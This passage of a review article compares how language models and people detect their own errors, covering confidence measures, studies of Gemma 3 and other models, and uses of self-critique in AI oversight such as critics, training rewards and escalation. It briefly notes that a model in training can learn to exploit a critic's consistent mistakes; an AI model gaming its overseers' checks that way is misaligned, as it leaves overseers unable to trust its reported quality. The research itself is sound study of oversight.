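These models did not use extended reasoning, which seems to make repeated errors more likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers across five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. The same was true in all nine comparisons limited to the problems that each version got wrong. In some cases, when a model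 gave its answer a high probability, the answer was likely to be right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on.

Some repeated errors come from the way a question is laid out. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong every time on 28% of the cases tested from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the researchers shuffled the options, the model's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of the questions. Unless the order is changed, a model that chooses an option because of its position looks as consistent as one that has learned something false.

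### Preferring one's own answer without being lenient

Shared errors can also look like favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions, including their own. Each judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this, and neither the quality of the answers nor being told which model wrote them explained it.

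A judge could favor its own answer without being lenient. The answer reflects what the judge has learned about the subject, so it will look right to the judge even if the judge doesn't know who wrote it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found evidence for this. To reduce the judge's preference for its own answer, the researchers had it paraphrase a competitor's answer so that both would be in its own style. Harmful self-preference increased instead. The researchers suggest that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with.

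### People judging their own arguments

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, ran an experiment on people that resembles Khullar and colleagues' comparison. They gave 237 people five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain why. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside someone else's answer and argument, and could change their minds.

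On one problem, the researchers falsely told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as another person's. About half later said they had noticed. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were while producing their arguments. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then argued for it, with a chance to change it. The table covers the participants who didn't notice the swap, on the problem where it took place.

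| What participants did | Valid answers accepted (%) | Invalid answers accepted (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept their intuitive answer while arguing for it (second experiment) | 76 | 80 |
| Accepted their own argument as someone else's (first experiment) | 59 | 34 |
| Accepted their own argument as someone else's (second experiment) | 57 | 31 |

T is the share of valid arguments that people accepted, and F is the share of invalid ones. When people were defending their own answers, T − F was about −4 points, so they showed no ability to tell the two apart. When they thought the same arguments were someone else's, it rose to about 25 points. Like the models that rated their own code, people were more generous towards their own work and worse at telling good from bad.

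Besides changing the apparent author, the swap made participants believe they had given a different answer, so they thought they disagreed with the argument they were judging. Trouche and colleagues think this partly explains the result, because people examine an argument closely when they reject its conclusion, whoever made it. The experiment doesn't show how critical people would be of a stranger's argument for a conclusion they shared.

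The design also helped participants who had been wrong, because the researchers attributed the valid answer to them whenever their own was invalid. Some may have rejected their old argument because they now saw the right answer beside it, much as a model can recognise a fact it would not have produced. Seeing the problem again doesn't explain the improvement, since participants had not improved when they looked at it a second time while defending their answers.

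### Proofreading one's own writing

Many writers find it harder to spot mistakes in their own text than in someone else's. In the early 1990s, psychologists tested this by having people spend 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and, 20 minutes later, look for errors such as "student like" instead of "student life". People found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by others.

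By contrast, people found more errors in another person's essay if they had first read an error-free version of it. This suggested that the disadvantage in proofreading one's own work came from having written it. But after a second experiment, with two weeks between writing and proofreading, the psychologists concluded that the disadvantage probably came from extreme familiarity, not authorship itself.

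The effect may also be small. Three decades later, other psychologists repeated the comparison while tracking readers' eye movements, and found no difference in their first experiment. In their second, they had people study their own text to make it overfamiliar, and found only a weak difference that could have been due to chance. The time people spent proofreading was a better predictor of how many errors they found, with those who took longer finding more.

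### How far the parallel holds

People and models are most alike in that both can reject work they had accepted, once it appears as someone else's. The cause seems to differ. Trouche and colleagues changed people's judgements by misleading them about who had written an argument and what they themselves had concluded. Khullar and colleagues found that statements about authorship barely affected models' judgements, but the work's position in the conversation affected them a great deal. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because nobody told the models that they had previously reached the opposite conclusion.

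The proofreading experiments suggest another possible parallel, since a model's own wording is highly predictable to it, as a writer's is to the writer. But this predictability can't fully explain the bias in models, because the ratings were much more accurate in the new conversation, even though the patches were worded the same.

A model starts a new conversation with no memory of having written anything, unlike a writer who returns to an essay after two weeks and still remembers some of it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes using this lack of memory by always reviewing work in a separate session. It's reasonable to expect this to remove Tsui's blind spot, as the paper does, but that is untested because the paper didn't measure the blind spot directly.

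A new session of the same model can't supply missing knowledge or correct a false belief. A different model can sometimes help with both, as a colleague can help a writer, but this help may become less reliable as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer.

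## Human error monitoring compared with that of models

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people catch their own mistakes, and researchers now test language models with the same theories and measures. Much of this work builds on a 1990 paper by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, which distinguished monitoring (judging how one's own thinking is going) from control (acting on that judgement). A student who feels unsure of a date is monitoring, and exercises control by looking it up. Either can fail without the other. The student might feel sure of a wrong date, or feel unsure and hand in the essay without checking.

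Metacognition consists of monitoring and control. In self-critique, the model's verdict on its answer is a form of monitoring, and retrying, revising or withholding the answer is control. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers who study models often use the term more loosely, for any procedure in which a model reflects on its output and revises it.

### Why a single signal cannot reveal an error

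Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out what a person needs in order to notice a mistake. Suppose someone has to say whether dots on a screen are drifting left or right. The person gets a noisy impression, X, which averages +1 when the dots drift right and −1 when they drift left, and chooses "right" if X is above zero. In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same X that made the choice. If the two directions are equally likely and the noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, Bayes' rule gives

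confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²)).

Since |X| is never negative, confidence is never below 50%. The person is guessing when X is close to zero and nearly certain when |X| is large. But no value of X makes someone choose "right" and then think "left" more likely, so the person can be unsure of a choice but can't conclude that it was a mistake.

Evidence that arrives after a choice can lead a person to believe the choice was wrong. For example, with σ = 1, an impression of 0.4 leads to the choice "right" with 69% confidence. If a second, independent impression of −1.2 follows, the total is −0.8, and confidence in "right" falls to 17%.

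Fleming and Daw's second-order model is more general than a first-order model. The person uses one signal to make a choice and another to judge it, and the two signals are only partly correlated. The person judges the choice as if someone else had made it, by combining the judging signal with knowledge of what the choice was. The model detects most errors when the judging signal is accurate and only weakly correlated with the choosing signal. If the two signals are identical, the model becomes first-order and can't detect any errors.

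Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. This objection is sound for a first-order system, which judges a choice using the same signal that produced it, but not for a second-order system, because its judging signal can contain information that played no part in the choice.

The theory also predicts that people will judge themselves more accurately after choosing than before, because the choice is evidence about the signal that led to it. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which people's self-judgements improved when they had information about their own action.

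Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to language models in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*. They treat the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer as the first-order signal. They argue that if the model always writes the most likely next word, this signal favours the chosen answer by definition and provides no basis for detecting an error.

When a question has many possible answers, a model can sometimes conclude from its own probabilities alone that its chosen answer is probably wrong, but not that another answer is better. For example, it might give its chosen answer a probability of 30% and seven others 10% each.

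### Fast corrections and slower awareness

In experiments that Patrick Rabbitt began publishing in 1966, people made quick choices under time pressure and often corrected their mistakes without being told they had made any. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews this work. Some corrections came within 10–20 milliseconds of the error, too soon for the person to have seen the mistake and reacted to it. People sometimes corrected errors even when told not to.

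Rabbitt thought people could correct themselves because the brain keeps processing evidence after a response has begun. He compared it to a committee that acts on the first few votes, then finds when the rest come in that the majority voted the other way. Consistent with this, people corrected themselves less well when the stimulus had appeared only briefly, which left less evidence to process.

Deliberately reporting an error is a different process from correcting it. Reporting is slower, and a distracting task disrupts it more easily. People can also correct errors without noticing them. In experiments that required people to look away from a target, they corrected all their errors but noticed only about half. Recordings of brain activity show a similar division. One electrical signal appears within about a tenth of a second of an error and is equally strong whether or not the person notices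 the error. A later signal appears reliably only when the person notices.

In 2010, Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found an especially clear split between how skilled typists' fingers responded to errors and what the typists reported. While people typed words, the computer secretly inserted errors into some correct words and repaired some of the typists' real errors. The typists' fingers slowed down after real errors, even repaired ones, but not after inserted ones. Their explicit reports instead matched what appeared on the screen, and they tended to take the blame for errors the computer had inserted and the credit for words it had repaired.

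A person can therefore misreport an error that another part of their mind tracks correctly. If models resemble typists in this way, their internal activity could contain evidence of mistakes that they miss when judging their own work.

### Does judging need the same skill as doing?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to recognise that they lack it. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write ungrammatical sentences and fail to spot them. In their tests of humour, grammar and logical reasoning, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd.

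If the same held for models, those that most needed self-critique would be the least able to use it. But critics of the human study pointed out that its pattern can arise without any difference in self-knowledge. The bottom quarter of any group averages about the 12th percentile, and the top quarter about the 88th. If everyone guessed the 62nd percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by 50 points and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by 26. Chance adds to the effect, because some people land in the bottom quarter through bad luck, and an accurate estimate of their usual ability then looks like overconfidence.

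In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths tested these explanations with a rational model of self-assessment. In their model, people start with a belief about their ability and adjust it by how well each problem seemed to go. When that evidence is weak, even a rational person stays close to the starting belief, so poor performers overestimate themselves and strong ones do the opposite. But in data from thousands of people, the researchers found that poor performers were also less able to tell whether their individual answers were right. Kruger and Dunning's explanation therefore seems partly correct, although the gap they found between the 12th and 62nd percentiles is weak evidence for it.

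Skill at a task limits how well someone can judge their own results, but it doesn't guarantee good judgement. Fleming and Daw cite people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual part of the brain. They can identify objects well above chance, yet they have little idea which of their answers are right.

### Separating self-knowledge from task skill

Because skill and self-judgement are linked, a better score for self-judgement may only reflect greater skill at the task. Psychologists separate the two with measures from signal detection theory, which Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend for models. The basic measure of skill on a two-way choice is

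d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative. It says "positive" to 84% of the positive sentences (hits) and 16% of the negative ones (false alarms). Since z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, d′ is about 2. A model that says "positive" to 93% and 31% also has a d′ of about 2. It is equally skilled but readier to say "positive".

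Meta-d′ measures how much information the confidence ratings contain, expressed as the d′ that a perfect judge of its own answers would need to produce those ratings. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the choice, and lower if some of it is lost. It can exceed 1 if the judgement draws on information that the choice did not, as in a second-order system. Fleming and Daw write that studies of people routinely find ratios above 1.

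The AUROC of confidence ratings, the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one, lacks this correction for skill. Two models can both use all the available information perfectly, with no bias towards either answer, and still differ in AUROC. A model with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.66, while one with a d′ of 2 is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.80. Both have a ratio of exactly 1. The second model's AUROC is higher because more of its cases are clear-cut, not because it is better at judging its own answers.

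Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium on three tasks: labelling the sentiment of a sentence, telling spoken sentences from written ones, and detecting a deleted "the". Each model judged 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings contained most of the available information but never all of it.

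AUROC closely followed skill, measured by d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The two measures of self-knowledge conflicted in one comparison, where DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower ratio than Mistral on spoken and written sentences.

Recent work has found that the ratio isn't completely independent of skill or bias. It also assumes a choice between two options. Researchers can apply it to open questions by labelling each answer right or wrong, but its assumptions may then fail. Users deciding which answers to check usually care how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, whether through self-knowledge or skill, and the ratio doesn't measure that.

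High accuracy can also make self-knowledge look better than it is. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), Park, Meyerson and colleagues asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's claims matched its results 90.7% of the time, more often than those of GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so its claims would have matched more often if it had always said "yes". The researchers also applied the formula for d′ to these claims, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model's answer was right and a false alarm if it was wrong. Gemini scored 0.68, while the other two scored about 0.95.

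### Confidence in probabilities and in words

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. When models wrote answers to open questions and then estimated the probability that each was true, the results were encouraging and improved with model size. The researchers also trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they would know the answer to a question. These predictions carried over to new kinds of question, but with poorer calibration.

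Many later studies instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, partly because companies often don't reveal their models' internal probabilities. The model then generates this number as it does any other text. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common numbers made up 78–92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but was right on only 79% of those.

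All the models' confidence ratings were more informative on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale, as measured by Dai and Wang's version of the meta-d′ ratio. Some of the models' apparent lack of self-knowledge on the usual scale therefore comes from how they use numbers. These ratios aren't comparable with Servajean and Servajean's, because Dai and Wang calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of from the choices.

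### How Gemma 3 judges its trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues examined the steps from monitoring to correction in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They had the model answer 7,227 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset without written reasoning and describe its confidence in words such as "likely". In a separate prompt, they gave it each question with its own answer and had it judge whether the answer was correct, replying Y or N. Finally, they gave it its verdict and had it answer again.

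Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers summarize this as a d′ of 1.67, which here measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't measure skill at trivia and, unlike the meta-d′ ratio, isn't adjusted for that skill.

Gemma initially answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. Keeping only the answers it approved would raise accuracy to about 82%, so its approvals are of limited use. Its rejections are more informative, since more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. A model like this can be useful for flagging answers to check, even though it misses most of its errors.

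The researchers also had GPT-4o write wrong answers for 1,929 of the questions. The d′ was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for irrelevant ones, and Gemma was less inclined to approve answers in general. These answers were easier to catch than the model's own mistakes, as are errors that researchers insert into a model's reasoning.

When Gemma answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved. About a third of the changed answers were right in both cases, so its verdict affected whether it revised a wrong answer but not how often the revision was right. The researchers' significance test implies that Gemma corrected roughly 300 wrong answers, about one in six, and replaced about 40 right answers, fewer than one in a hundred, with wrong ones.

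The instructions may account for some of the gain. Kumaran and colleagues chose factual questions so that a model would have no written reasoning to revisit. Their first prompt ruled out any reasoning or explanation, but the second answers often included some. A fairer comparison would allow Gemma to reason briefly both times.

### A judgement formed before the model is asked

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for the source of the verdicts in Gemma's internal activity. The checking prompt had a line break between the answer and the request to verify it. A language model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. Any evaluation found there therefore happened before the model processed the request.

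The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activity at this point and compared them with the best predictions from Gemma's outputs, such as its stated confidence and the probability of its answer. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| What the classifier predicts | From Gemma's outputs | From activity at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The verdict, for all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
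| The verdict, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The second row concerns error detection, since Gemma detects an error when it judges a wrong answer to be wrong. A classifier used Gemma's internal activity to predict almost perfectly which errors Gemma would catch. However, the researchers trained the classifier to predict Gemma's verdict, not whether the answer was right. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma's internal activity contains information about the errors it approved, as the typists' finger movements did about the errors they approved.

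The last row shows how well the activity also predicts which errors Gemma can fix. The AUROC of 0.614 is better than chance, whereas Gemma's outputs gave no useful information about this. But a successful correction would still get a lower score than an unsuccessful one almost 40% of the time. The AUROC was higher for Qwen2.5 7B, at 0.774.

To test whether the signal affects the verdict, the researchers replaced the answer in Gemma's input with uninformative averages, which cut d′ from 1.17 to 0.09 on a sample of 1,000 questions. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, in one middle layer, brought d′ back to 0.89, so the signal there is enough to recover most of Gemma's ability to detect errors. But removing that signal from an otherwise normal run had no effect. The end of the answer seems to carry the same information, because removing both did more damage than removing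 the end of the answer alone.

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a second-order system for judging confidence. Their best evidence is that, for wrong answers, stated confidence predicted the verdict (AUROC 0.74) but the probability of the answer didn't (0.48). The verdict must therefore depend on something besides that probability.

It is less clear that this second signal is more accurate. Across all the questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the probability of the answer. Stated confidence and the verdict may agree partly because they are wrong on the same questions. In Fleming and Daw's theory, a judging signal can catch some errors without being better than the choosing signal, but it has to be wrong on different occasions.

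### Knowing without acting

Good monitoring is of little use unless it leads to action. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, asked nine models to rate their chance of success before and after solving each problem. Higher ratings went with higher accuracy, but the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. The length of the reasoning is only a rough measure of effort, so a model may respond to doubt in ways this comparison misses.

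The researchers then supplied the missing control from outside the model. They fitted a simple rule to Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings on 100 problems with known answers and used it to decide when the model should try again. On each new attempt, the model saw its previous answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not its earlier reasoning. A final step chose among the attempts.

On 1,859 difficult questions in science, programming and image-based reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Aggregating four attempts on every question reached only 53.7% and cost almost twice as much. Extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gain, but it reflects the feedback between attempts as well as the rule.

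The ratings were useful for deciding which questions needed more work, but they varied too little between attempts at the same question to help choose among the answers. Cao and colleagues therefore left them out of the final step.

In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne gave 12 leading models and 460 people the same tasks, which tested whether they recognised uncertainty, acted on it and learned from feedback. Most models gave useful estimates of their confidence but didn't act on them appropriately, and only one combined good estimates with sensible bets. People also had trouble acting appropriately on their own uncertainty, but they tended to be too afraid of losses, while models were overconfident. People were clearly better than models only at noticing when a question needed clarification.

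Models can adjust their decisions when a prompt makes the stakes explicit. Servajean and Servajean told three models that one of two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In most cases the models became less likely to give that answer, as a cautious person would be. This adjustment depended on the prompt describing the risk, whereas Cao and colleagues' models had to respond to their own uncertainty.

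### Does control improve with size?

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that larger models get better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own. The study tested 35 models on 130 cases from fields such as medicine and software. Each model analysed a case, reviewed its own analysis, and then reconsidered after seeing eight other models' views. Other language models scored the results, including how well each model judged the quality of reasoning (evaluation) and how well it adjusted its approach and resisted unjustified pressure (control).

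The researchers' own scores don't support the claim. The table compares smaller and larger models of the same generation.

| Smaller and larger model | Evaluation | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 | 46.3 → 66.0 | 62.1 → 72.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 | 66.8 → 67.5 | 81.0 → 82.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | 41.5 → 56.4 | 42.6 → 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 69.7 → 72.9 | 76.0 → 80.1 |
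| Qwen 3 8B and 32B | 53.0 → 59.6 | 67.7 → 70.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B and 397B | 62.2 → 68.4 | 73.5 → 79.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 29.8 → 37.0 | 37.4 → 50.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 → 69.7 | 82.1 → 74.2 |

Evaluation and control scores both rise in every pair of models except the Claude pair, where both fall. The two scores may not measure separate abilities, since a single general factor accounts for 80% of the differences between models.

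It is also uncertain how much either score reflects the ability to catch errors. The researchers designed 100 of the 130 cases to have no single correct answer, so revisions in those cases can be reasonable or unreasonable but can't fix a mistake. In a check on five models, prompting with a list of specific questions about weak points raised the share of claims that models revised from 37% to 96%. A model that revises nearly everything may be following the instruction more than responding to doubt.

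Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, found no general effect of model size on monitoring. Monitoring got worse with size in the Qwen models, improved in the GPT-5.4 models and stayed about the same in the Gemma models. Ranking the 20 models by self-monitoring largely reversed their ranking by accuracy. Model family seems to matter at least as much as size, as it did for the generation-verification gap.

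### Where the comparison breaks down

The human and machine experiments often involve different kinds of mistake. Rabbitt's subjects made slips under time pressure on easy tasks, so they usually knew the right response. Yeung and Summerfield point out that on hard perceptual judgements, which more time doesn't resolve, people are rarely certain that they made a mistake. Gemma's trivia errors seem closer to this second kind, since most of its changed answers were still wrong. Comparing its detection of 32% of its trivia errors with people's near-perfect correction of slips would therefore be misleading.

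The extra information also comes from different sources in people and in Gemma. A person who has just responded may still be processing what they saw, which can lead them to reverse their decision. Gemma received no new information about the question between answering and checking. Kumaran and colleagues compare its advantage when checking to recognition, because it could assess the completed answer as a whole rather than having to produce it.

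Human self-reports are an imperfect standard too. In a later review, Fleming describes people's confidence as an inference from a model of their own mind, which may be inaccurate. Neither a person who rates an answer as 80% likely to be right nor a language model that writes "80" is simply reporting an internal measurement. People and models can produce similar ratings by different means, and few studies besides Petrova and colleagues' have given both the same tasks.

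After an error, people usually respond more slowly on the next trial, probably to avoid another mistake, and over time they learn from their errors. Unless developers train it further, a language model can learn from an error only while a record of the error remains in the conversation, because its weights normally stay the same from one question to the next.

Mark Steyvers and Megan Peters argued in 2025 that human and machine metacognition still differ in important ways. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, these differences include how much feedback and training can improve metacognition, and whether it is one general ability or specific to each task.

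There is early evidence from models on both points. Park and colleagues trained five small models on English trivia, rewarding them for right answers and for correctly reporting whether they knew the answer. Their d′ for self-knowledge rose from 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02, about the level of GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement carried over to other sets of questions, other languages and invented facts the models had only recently learned.

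Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that this generality has limits. They repeated their experiment with a task in which Gemma had to say whether one statement follows from another. The internal signal for detecting errors carried over between this task and trivia, but the signal for whether Gemma could fix an error was specific to each task.

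## What self-critique can support in oversight

People who oversee AI systems could use self-critique to point reviewers to flaws, train models, decide which work needs a person's attention, or certify that work is safe. A critic can miss many flaws and still be useful if it is only helping a reviewer who reads the work anyway, but not if it is certifying work that nobody will look at again.

### What objections and approvals are worth

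A model's objection to its own answer can be much stronger evidence than its approval. The table shows Kumaran and colleagues' trivia results for Gemma 3 27B, scaled to 1,000 answers. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers (T) and 68% of its incorrect ones (F).

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma approves | 740 | 167 | 907 |
| Gemma rejects | 15 | 78 | 93 |

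Of the 93 answers that Gemma rejects, 78 are wrong, or about 84%. Of the 907 that it approves, 167 are wrong, or about 18%. A rejection multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − F)/(1 − T), which is 0.32/0.02, or 16. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F, or only 1.44.

A reviewer with time to check 93 answers would find about 23 errors by choosing at random and 78 by checking the ones Gemma rejected. A reviewer who checked only the rejected answers would miss 167 errors.

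Gemma's objections are good evidence of an error because it rarely rejects its right answers and gives many wrong ones. Suppose another model rejected right and wrong answers at the same rates as Gemma but answered 99% of questions correctly. Out of 1,000 answers, it would reject about 20 right ones and 3 wrong ones, so only 14% of its objections would be justified. As a model becomes more accurate, most of its objections will become false alarms unless it also gets better at recognising its right answers.

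### Pointing reviewers to flaws

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of long passages. They asked people to write as many criticisms of the summaries as they could. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect.

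With the critiques, people found flaws in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without them. Their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but people also found more serious ones.

These results alone could mean that the critiques persuaded people to report flaws that weren't there. The planted flaws provide a check, because the people who wrote the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them. Reviewers found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for reviewers working alone. Assisted reviewers wrote more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary instead of 0.2.

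People wrote the planted flaws, so the best-checked result is about a model's critiques of human work. The model's own summaries had no independent list of flaws to check its critiques against. Even with help, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues applied the same idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to write critiques that people rated highly. To obtain code with known flaws, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.

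Contractors preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time when the bugs had arisen naturally, and more than 80% of the time when the bugs had been inserted. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique, though the researchers expect that some people could have done better than the model.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. Reviewers who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer spurious complaints than CriticGPT made alone. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they helped mainly by filtering out bad comments.

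McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a person had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second reviewers who saw no critique. The difference could come from CriticGPT picking out worse answers, from its critiques influencing the reviewers, or from both.

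By late 2025, OpenAI was using a more capable reviewer in everyday programming. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* how they trained it to search a whole project and run code. OpenAI's Codex agent writes code with the same underlying model, so when the reviewer checks Codex's code, the model is critiquing its own work, though in a separate task.

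They made the reviewer more selective, accepting that it would miss some bugs, because programmers ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. If P is the probability that a comment is correct, the expected benefit of making the comment is

P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if the chance that it identifies a real bug is above about 21%. A critic can therefore be wrong most of the time and still help a reviewer, provided that its comments are quick to check and missed bugs would waste much more time.

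The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex wrote alone. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both. But these figures leave out the problems it missed. In a separate test on known bugs, it found a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when the researchers limited its reasoning.

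### Supplying a training signal

Developers can also use a model's judgements in place of human ratings during training. The critic must be more reliable for this than for helping a reviewer, because training favours whatever the critic rewards. Occasional random mistakes may average out over many examples, but a model can learn to exploit a mistake the critic makes consistently.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-critique to make a model less harmful without human labels for harmful answers. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers. The model then criticised each answer according to a written principle and rewrote it. In one example, it recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy, and rewrote it to advise against getting into the wifi.

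The researchers repeated the process four times for each request, choosing one of 16 principles at random each time, and trained a new model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers according to the principles, and the researchers used its choices to build a reward for reinforcement learning. People judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm.

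The written critiques seem to have contributed little to the larger models' revisions. When Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique first, small models did worse but large models did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though its revisions were usually less harmful than the original answers.

The objection that a model would already have avoided any flaw it could recognise also does not apply to constitutional self-critique. The starting model had been trained to be helpful, not harmless, so its answers contained harms that it could recognise when asked. The principles gave it a new standard to apply. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that self-critique can correct errors that a model's training already discouraged.

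Too much training on these judgements made the models worse. Some responded too harshly or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting the principles and by no longer treating the model's choices as near certainties during training.

Critique and revision is less dependable in small models. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after disabling their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Two Llama-based models improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice harm in their own answers, though they scored fairly well on multiple-choice tests of recognising it. The study used only 90 requests. Disabling refusals also damaged some models more than others, so the differences may not hold for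 unaltered models.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) reports that training an 8B Llama 3 model with the full method improved harmlessness by 40% and reduced helpfulness by 9%. It also reports signs of model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from training on its own flawed output.

For questions with right answers, Song and colleagues found that the gain from a model's judgements almost disappeared within two or three rounds of repeating the process. Trębacz and colleagues use separate critics for training and for programmers, because a good critic for training may be a bad one for people. In training, they want the critic to catch as many errors as possible and can tolerate false alarms, but programmers need it to be selective.

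### Deciding when to escalate

A model can also handle most cases itself and pass the ones it is unsure about to a person. This works if those are the cases where the model does badly and the person does better.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with a system that searches the web to decide whether a sentence is accurate. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, took the most common verdict, and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. The system assessed the reliability of its own verdicts rather than critiquing sentences it had written. People judged the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 62% or lower.

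| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 (%) | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 87.7 | 60.5 |
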